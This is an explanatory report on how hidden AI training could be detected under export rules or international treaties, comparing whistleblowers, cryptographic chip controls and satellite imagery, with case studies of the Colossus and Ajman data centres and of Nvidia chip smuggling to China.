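# Whistleblowers, chip controls and satellites as ways to find hidden AI training

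## What has to be found, and three ways of looking for it

An AI model is created in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Governments have begun to restrict these chips, and the United States has limited sales of its most capable ones to China since 2022. Researchers have also drafted international agreements that would cap training runs themselves. Someone may break either kind of rule in secret, by smuggling chips, by building a data centre without declaring it, or by running a forbidden computation in a declared one. Verification means checking whether anyone has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust a rival to do the same. The quality of verification therefore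 partly decides which rules states will accept.

### Why compute leaves traces

Most verification proposals rely on monitoring compute, the calculating capacity used for AI, measured in chips or operations performed. Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those for free and carry them on a disk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for preferring compute: advanced AI requires it, it takes up physical space, a supplier can withhold it, an inspector can count it, and few companies make or own it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

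*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training runs at levels between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 per cent of its rated speed. A run of 10^27 operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or a million H100s running for a month, or 100,000 running for nine and a half months. A thousand H100s would reach the 10^24 cap in a month.

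Anyone who assembles chips in such numbers leaves traces in the supply chain, in power use and in the people involved. The chips leave sales records and customs papers because they come through a narrow supply chain, in which three firms make the fast memory they need and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Power use is harder to disguise. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and nearly all of it turns into heat that cooling equipment must carry out of the building. The people involved in a single site include AI researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025).

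These traces appear at different times, which matters for catching a violation early. Purchase records can predate a training run by years. Heat shows only while the machines are on, but people remember what they did long after the machines are switched off. Hiding one trace also does little to hide the others. Chips bought through shell companies still have to be cooled, and burying the cooling plant takes workers who could later report it.

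These methods won't work indefinitely, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute and newer chips fit more compute into less space. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime can keep a given capability out of reach forever, and that verification should instead be used to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

### How large the largest sites are

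The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres and rates them by megawatts of IT power, the electricity their computing equipment can draw, and by H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the performance of their mixed stock. In November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws 800 megawatts on average. The largest site by computing capacity was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. It had 1.11 million H100-equivalents, against 818,000 at New Carlisle, but only 946 megawatts of power, because the two sites use different chips. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent and New Carlisle about 1.27. SpaceXAI is nearing 1.44 million physical chips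 in operation across all its sites, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

The power figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of the figures in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400.

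The largest computing sites are growing so fast that any threshold soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so power per unit of compute at the record sites falls by about 30 per cent a year. This leaves less electricity and heat to detect each year for the same amount of computing.

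The giant American sites are not typical of the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. By September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. These sites were easier to find than secret ones would be, because hardly any of the owners were hiding them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group discovers sites largely through company announcements, news, other databases and social media, and only then uses satellite images and building permits to work out their size.

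### Three tasks

Someone who wants to break a limit on AI training has three options, and the verifier (the body that checks compliance) has a different task for each.

The violator can build a site and tell nobody. The task is then to search a whole country for undeclared sites.

A more modest cheat declares the site but understates what is in it, or sends some of the chips elsewhere. Detecting this requires counting chips. The count also helps with the search for undeclared sites, because the hidden stock can be no larger than the number of chips ever made, minus those scrapped and those an inspector has counted. This limit is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, though knowing the owner does not establish where the chips are. Of the other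 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners.

An operator's last option is to declare the site and the chips truthfully but lie about what they compute. Most chips that run finished models for customers can also train new ones, and a large data centre may run many unrelated jobs at once, so inspectors have to check the workloads as well as the site's size and chip count. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how a meter on the site's power supply can pick up the regular rhythm of a training run without relying on the operator's word.

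Baker and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way and draw an uncomfortable consequence. A violator needs only one way through and will choose the easiest, so the chance of detection for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would catch a hidden site with probability 0.5, missing chips with probability 0.9 and a false account of a workload with probability 0.95. The system as a whole then catches a sensible violator half the time, and further work on the 0.95 buys nothing. (The rule of thumb leaves out a violator who cheats a little on every task and adds up the proceeds.)

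### Three sources

Whistleblowers are insiders who deliberately report a breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts contractors and local residents as well as employees. Interviewees and the informants of intelligence services are similar sources. People can help with all three tasks: an electrician may know that a building exists, a warehouse manager how many servers arrived, and an engineer what the servers ran. Scher and colleagues value whistleblowers most for international verification, because they know things that foreign inspectors have no other way to learn. But whistleblowers are hard to rely on. Their reports may be partial, biased or false, a state can keep a project small and choose loyal staff, and nobody can plan when a whistleblower will come forward.

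Cryptographic chip controls rest on a secret key inside the chip or in a device beside it. The chip uses the key to sign a message, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip and no other. From this one ability designers get several functions. A chip can sign a reply to a distant server, whose operator infers from the delay roughly where the chip is (location verification). It can sign a statement about its own identity, software or activity (attestation). Or it can refuse to work until it receives a fresh signed permission. These controls suit the counting of chips and the checking of workloads. They help with undeclared sites only indirectly, when a chip turns up in the wrong country or stops replying, and a chip that never had the feature gives no warning at all. Everything also depends on the key staying secret. According to MIRI's *Summary*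 of its research on verification, a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use it to fake the location. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI.)

Imagery from satellites and aircraft shows construction work, buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors also detect heat. Imagery is best suited to finding undeclared sites. It also helps somewhat with counting chips, since analysts can estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, and power limits how many chips can run there. It reveals almost nothing about workloads. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and expect some confusion with other industrial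 buildings too.

### What each method needs from the other side

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by whose agreement each one requires.

| Group | What it requires | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nothing from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | The suspected state's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
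| Hardware-dependent | Rules on how manufacturers build chips | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting |

Whistleblowers and satellites fall under national technical means, and chip controls are hardware-dependent. These three sources often lead to inspections, which are not compared here. A tip or a photograph gives inspectors a reason to demand entry and shows them where to look.

This scheme is a little generous in counting whistleblowers among national technical means, which are meant to work without access granted by the suspected state. A government needs nobody's permission to receive a tip from abroad, but the suspected state has a lot of control over whether the person with the tip can contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues recognize this and sensibly suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff, but those interviews would also require the state to grant access.

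The groups also differ in readiness. States have used satellites and informants for decades, while the chip methods still need research, and millions of chips without such features are already in use. Experts consulted about hardware that rival states could rely on disagree widely. The most optimistic estimates recorded by the UN Scientific Advisory Board are two years and tens of millions of dollars, while other experts think it is impossible.

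### Five questions for every case

Comparing a satellite with an informant requires a common set of questions, and five will do.

A description of what a source reveals has to be specific, because finding a large building with cooling towers is very different from finding a training run above the limit, and people easily confuse the two.

A method can miss AI training because of its own limits, as when a photograph shows only the outside of a building. It can also miss training that someone has deliberately hidden, so a method that works well on careless operators may fail against one who knows how it works.

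A detection method should be judged partly by how often it raises a false alarm, a signal of a breach where there is none. When breaches are rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the power meter caught at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of innocent cases. If a test with those rates were applied to 1,000 workloads, one of them a secret training run, it would very probably catch that run but also raise about ten false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads only to questions, but much less so if it leads to sanctions.

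The methods differ in how early they can give a warning. Wasil and colleagues call a warning early if it comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a photograph of the foundations can leave many months for diplomacy. A test of workloads cannot detect anything until a training run has begun, and a run takes months, or weeks if the site is big enough.

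The methods differ in how much the inspected party must cooperate. A satellite passing overhead needs no cooperation. Other methods require the party to allow something, such as staff talking to outsiders, or to help actively, such as by installing approved hardware and not tampering with it.

### Export rules and treaties

The answer to the last question depends heavily on which rule the verifier is trying to enforce. A single country sets an export rule. The United States can order Nvidia, an American company, to build a feature into its chips, demand records from exporters, and protect informants in its own courts, all without the foreign buyer's agreement. The opponent is often a smuggler or a shell company, and the offence is simply that the chip is somewhere it should not be. MIRI remarks that some verification tools would be more than domestic regulators need, since companies at home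 tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law.

A treaty between rivals removes most of those advantages. The inspected party is a state, which may have laboratories that can open a chip and police who can silence an engineer. It holds its chips legally, so knowing where they are helps little, and inspectors mainly need to find out how they are used. The state will also suspect the verifier's hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore asks for components that detect tampering and for audits by several countries, so that each side can be satisfied the other has not planted a back door.

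The inspected state may not depend on foreign chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site using only domestic chips and has switched part of it on. A location feature in every Nvidia chip would not reveal such a site. This hardly matters for enforcing American export controls, because no controlled chip has been diverted, but finding such sites could be the central problem for a treaty that limits training.

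A treaty can oblige its parties to declare their sites and admit inspectors, whereas a US official looking for smuggled chips has no list of Chinese data centres and no right to visit one. Treaties also require a different standard of evidence. A secret tip is enough to open a criminal investigation, but Wasil and colleagues point out that classified intelligence is a poor basis for open discussion in international forums. A commercial satellite photograph is more useful there because any government that doubts it can buy its own.

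## Satellite images of two data centres: Colossus in Memphis and Ajman in the UAE

Epoch AI and a few others track data centres with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) was the first published general assessment of what such images can and cannot show. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, followed one site in the United Arab Emirates through its construction and labelled the equipment at a working site in Memphis, Tennessee. The author had earlier helped to annotate images for Epoch AI, so the study is not an independent check on that group's estimates.

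The satellite cameras record reflected sunlight and produce images that look like ordinary photographs taken from above. How much the images show depends on their resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres. Epoch AI measured the main building at the Memphis site at about 0.07 square kilometres, or 700 such pixels, so anyone can use the free images to follow the construction of a roof that size. Identifying the equipment around the building takes images of 50 centimetres or better, and the small fans on some cooling units stand out only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

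### Construction at Ajman

The Emirati company Khazna announced its Ajman site in October 2024 as the region's first large data centre designed for AI, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The study compared the company's statements with images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

| Date | Khazna's statement | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
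| 14 October 2024 | | Outline of the perimeter, with a dark line of disturbed ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Construction has begun | |
| 3 April 2025 | | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | Steel structures are complete | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Metal framing close to complete, eastern end still bare |
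| 13 November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The October announcement was accurate, but the April one, which also appears in MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025), apparently was not. The study relies on the image of 3 April, taken 18 days before Khazna made its claim. The summer images are better evidence, because framing still going up in August cannot have been complete in April. The study leaves open the innocent explanation that Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

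The schedule slipped too. In October 2024 Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, according to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*. This was unrealistic, according to the study, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 Khazna was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. In December 2026, MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to hand the site over. That was 26 months after the announcement, so the analyst studying the satellite images had a better idea of the timetable than anyone who relied on the first press release.

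Khazna exaggerated its progress, whereas someone breaking a limit on AI training would want to understate it. Satellite images are just as useful for detecting understatement, because construction goes through the same visible stages either way: clearing, foundations, steel, roof, cladding, then cooling equipment and substations. Between the foundations and the roof, an analyst may also be able to see how many rows of computer racks the builders are planning for. Once the roof is on, only archived images can show this, so a verifier who becomes suspicious late depends on somebody having photographed the site at the right time. This is a good reason to photograph large building sites routinely.

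The earliest picture is a reason not to read too much into this success. Taken five months before Khazna's announcement, it shows two yards and some storage units that could have become almost anything. The author knew what they were from Khazna's later announcement.

### The equipment at Colossus

The Memphis site is Colossus 1, the older and smaller neighbour of Colossus 2. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, built it inside a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024 and puts 100,000 H100s in operation by 2 September, little more than four months later. At Ajman, observers had over a year to notice the project as the foundations, steel and roof were built, but a company that converts an existing building doesn't need to do that work.

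The study identifies the main hall in an image from 19 October 2025 by its size, central position and flat white roof. It notes that the hall might not be recognisable without the equipment next to it, because a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Colossus receives grid power through three substations, which appear in satellite images as grey concrete lots full of thin steel structures. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 megawatts for a small one and 150 for a large one. The third is about the size of the large one, which suggests that it also has a capacity of 150 megawatts. The utility's statement that xAI had requested a second 150 megawatts at the site supports this estimate. The inference was sound, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation nearby. In the UAE and China, substations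 are often inside buildings, so their sizes can't be compared this way.

The gas turbines that generate power on site stand in rows and have round exhaust stacks and square air filters. The backup generators, also in rows, look like pale shipping containers. Colossus had two kinds of cooling equipment at the time: cooling towers, which are large blocks with a few big fans on top, and air-cooled chillers, which are smaller boxes with many small fans.

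### The thirty-five turbines

Aerial photographs of the turbines exposed a breach of the rules. The chronology here comes from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that has taken legal action over the site. xAI began installing turbines shortly after the city's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024. Residents noticed them first. In August the centre asked the county health department for the permits, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines.

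An aircraft then photographed the site from the side and above, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. Together they could generate 422 megawatts, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). The Federation's study compares the 35 with 15 that xAI already had permission for. This seems to be a mistake, because xAI had only applied for a permit for 15, and the county did not grant it until July 2025. When the pictures came out in April, xAI had no permit for any of the turbines. County officials maintained that temporary turbines did not need one, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency contradicted this in January 2026.

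The mayor of Memphis replied that, according to xAI, only 15 of the turbines were running. An ordinary photograph could not show how many were running, so the aircraft made a second flight to take thermal images, which record heat. All but two of the 35 turbines were clearly hot, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025). In June civil rights campaigners gave notice of a lawsuit, and xAI began removing the surplus turbines. A satellite image of 1 July still showed at least 24, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The October image in the Federation's study shows 12.

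The public count came about ten months after the first turbines, though the study points out that someone could have bought satellite images and counted them earlier. Nobody did so until residents had complained. Similarly, neighbours of xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, complained of noise in November 2025. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* then used a thermal camera on a drone in January 2026 and found 15 turbines running there without permits. In both places residents complained first, and the images then provided a turbine count that officials had to answer.

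Turbines are among the easiest things to count at a data centre, because they stand outdoors and, in the United States, a campaign group can fly over them and publish the results. But they are a poor guide to how much computing goes on inside. In the spring of 2025, the turbines and grid connection at Colossus could together supply about 570 megawatts, roughly twice the 278 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the computing equipment at the time.

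### How Epoch AI turns fans into megawatts

Epoch AI prefers to look at cooling because few owners will pay for much more of it than they need. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this method works.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, because each type needs its own formula. The Omaha building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a statistical relation between their heat-removing capacity and visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. This relation gives an estimate of about 30 megawatts for each tower and 210.5 megawatts for all seven.

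The next step is to get from cooling to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling has to remove along with the heat from the computers. Multiplying IT power by a second ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness, gives the site's total power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, so with a ratio of 1.2 the Omaha building has between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power.

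A permit states that the cooling towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By standard conversions, that is 212 megawatts, less than 1 per cent from the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's estimate was also nearly perfect in the one other case where it had a true value for comparison. Where it had only an indirect reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value.

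These results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. Epoch AI acknowledges that its largest error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, and a photograph does not show how fast a fan can turn. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

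The best protection is a second line of evidence. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power and the generating equipment about 900, while a company filing implied at least 830, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of this kind have also caught Musk overstating his progress. In January 2026 he was describing Colossus 2 as a 1-gigawatt site when the images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported. (The site has since passed that mark, and at 1,246 megawatts Epoch AI now ranks it as the largest in the world by power.)

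### From megawatts to chips

To check compliance with a limit on AI training, a verifier needs to know the number of chips or, better, their combined performance. The simplest way to estimate the number of chips is to divide the data centre's power by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the server and network equipment. Colossus had about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

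According to the Federation's study, Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from 200 to 500 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Both ranges include the figures Anthropic gave when it agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, which were more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

Such a range is narrow enough to distinguish Colossus from a site with 10,000 chips, but too wide to catch some large false declarations. If the operator had declared 150,000 chips and installed 230,000, both numbers would be consistent with the image. The 80,000 undeclared chips, if they were H100s, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and some of the proposed treaties would forbid a run of that size.

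The type of chip adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus imply about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.1 for each of the newer B200s, which do about two and a half times as much work. A site with 300 megawatts could therefore hold around 216,000 H100s, or 145,000 B200s with the performance of 368,000 H100s. A site filled with B200s would have 70 per cent more computing capacity but may look the same from above. With power uncertain too, the range of 200 to 500 megawatts gives between 144,000 and 613,000 H100-equivalents.

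Epoch AI narrows this down by finding out which chips the owner has been buying and assuming that they go into service about three months later. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened in the spring of 2025 uses B200s. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, put their cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips. The assumption is reasonable for companies whose purchases are fairly well known, but it would be much weaker for an owner who bought chips through smugglers, or who made them domestically and published nothing.

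Cooling equipment can also change while the chips stay in place. In September 2025 Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some chillers at Colossus and was adding cooling towers, so it lowered its power estimate from 340 megawatts to 268. It raised the estimate back to 340 in November. The operator may have switched off some chips during the work, but nothing in the record suggests that it removed tens of thousands of them and then brought them back. A treaty inspector who saw only the images might have suspected that chips had been removed.

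### What thermal images add

All these estimates are of capacity. A site's use typically averages 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, and a new site may stand idle for months while its owner waits for chips or a grid connection. Ordinary images give a few hints about activity. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the entrances and coloured smears over the cooling fans as signs that two buildings were operating. The smears appear when a fan moves while the camera is recording.

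In December 2025 the company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their temperature, and the image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. A verifier could use such images to contradict an operator who says that a hall is empty, as the thermal images from the aircraft contradicted the claim about the turbines in Memphis. Repeated images could also show when a new hall starts operating.

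But the site in Rockdale is a bitcoin mine, where the computers only search for the numbers that earn new bitcoins. SatVu advertises the image as a demonstration of what it can do for data centres in general, and the heat from the mine's chillers and transformers does look like the heat from those at any other data centre. The method's main limit is that a thermal image can show that a site is consuming a lot of power, but not whether the power is going into bitcoin, an AI training run or a finished model that is answering customers.

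SatVu's description of the image as "near-real-time" is also somewhat inaccurate. The satellite most likely took it in 2023, before failing in orbit that December, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The company therefore had no working satellite when it published the picture. It launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and UP42's *SatVu* now lists new images from it for sale and includes a sample image of a data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Federation's study did not test thermal images but recommends further research on them.

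Thermal images may be most useful for spotting existing sites that have been converted into data centres. Helios, a former bitcoin mine in Texas, already had buildings and a strong power connection when its owner turned it into an AI data centre, so satellites that look for changes on the ground had little to detect. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, found the first hall running in thermal images taken on 31 July 2026, when an industry database still gave 30 November as the starting date. The owner had already said publicly that the hall was open, so the images only confirmed it.

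### The objection of Heim and Pilz

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI and computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The study responds that imagery cannot show chips indoors but is still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for broadly estimating capacity.

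That reply is a concession on most of the argument, and a necessary one. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with outdoor cooling. A power estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is useful for many purposes. Heim and Pilz were half right about the number of chips, since it can be calculated from the power only if the type of chip is known, and the type comes from sales records and company statements, with very little help from the image.

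Satellite images cannot show how a data centre's chips are used. In May 2026 all of the computing capacity at Colossus passed from one AI developer to a competitor, yet Epoch AI's image of 15 June shows no major change since February except some solar panels. If images do not show a change that large, they will not show the same company starting a forbidden training run either.

### Both sites were already known

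Neither case tested whether satellites can find a data centre. Khazna had announced Ajman, and the whole of Memphis knew about Colossus. The study is frank about this and considers imagery poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise without knowing where to look. Software that searches for them automatically is still largely an idea, since it would need a great many example images and would have to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. (Smaller data centres, which can sit inside ordinary commercial buildings, are harder still.)

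Epoch AI's experience is slightly more encouraging. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, it came across two more sites, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. So a search can succeed if something narrows it to a county and the builder uses a familiar design, though someone building in secret would try to avoid giving either clue.

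Searching a whole country by satellite would cost far more than monitoring a known site. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one complete set of images would cost 144 million dollars at 15 dollars per square kilometre, the bottom of the commercial price range. A government could afford that, and many have their own satellites. It would be harder to examine the images and decide which of the many large buildings with rooftop fans deserve a closer look. For the known site Colossus 1, Epoch AI's file contains five high-resolution images, and the study puts the price of such an image at between a few hundred and several thousand dollars.

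By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true share lies between 30 and 79 per cent. The share gives some idea of how much AI compute researchers can find by combining open sources with satellite images. Press accounts often give it as 15 per cent, which was correct in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) counted 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the 15 per cent figure with its date.

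Most of what the database leaves out is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and the many smaller ones could add up to a significant amount. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects, counties publish building permits and a utility will mark its substations on a satellite photograph. Without such documents, analysts would have to rely on satellite images alone.

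## Nvidia chips smuggled to China, and how the smuggling came to light

Anyone who wants to train a model in a hidden data centre first needs chips. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is the best-documented case of people acquiring compute in secret. The United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened the rule a year later. Smugglers are probably easier to catch than a government would be, because they need suppliers, shippers and customers, any of whom may talk. But a government that relied on foreign chips would have to obtain them in much the same way, so the smuggling cases suggest how others might discover its purchases.

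### How many chips

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes without naming its source. The source is most likely Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 466,000 chips for the two years. Many of these were newer than the H100, so together they were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. If someone had gathered all the chips in one place, which is very unlikely, they could have completed a training run of 10^27 operations in about six weeks.

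Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways, one based on how many leave the legal supply chain and the other on how many reach users there.

To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, Epoch AI adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25 per cent, partly because investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. If 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were confirmed, the true total would be 125,000 at one end of that range and a million at the other. Epoch AI's median estimate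 is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. At roughly the middle of both ranges, 75 dealers would each sell 1,600 chips, for a total of 120,000 a year. With an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

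The two results are reassuringly close, but each has a range spanning a factor of about nine or ten. Ranges that wide would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have also published estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
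| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

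Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price in the largest prosecuted case. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording where they were sent. Still, investigators can make the comparison without an informant or access to either country.

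### Four prosecutions

The details in this table come mostly from the US Justice Department. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, they are allegations.

| Case | Goods | Route | Start of scheme to charges | Earliest evidence on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted purchase for Thailand | 750 servers for about 170 million dollars, 600 of them with restricted chips | California to China through Thailand, but the orders fell through | 2023 to March 2026 | Tip from Nvidia and Supermicro |
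| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips worth at least 160 million dollars, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | October 2024 to October 2025, when the first defendant pleaded guilty | Interview with a logistics company |
| Supermicro | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips, bought for about 2.5 billion dollars | United States to Taiwan, Southeast Asia and then China | About October 2023 to March 2026 | Suspicions of the manufacturer's compliance staff |
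| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 chips | California to China | October 2022 to August 2025 | Export and business records |

Only the Thai case has a clear first clue. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy restricted chips in the names of Thai companies. Nvidia and Supermicro, a large American maker of AI servers, tipped off the authorities, according to the criminal complaint as reported by The Daily Signal. The purchases had apparently fallen through by February 2024. Two years later, border officers at Newark airport held one defendant's phone, which contained a group chat about the plan, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The sellers' checks worked here, but such checks only catch buyers with weak cover stories.

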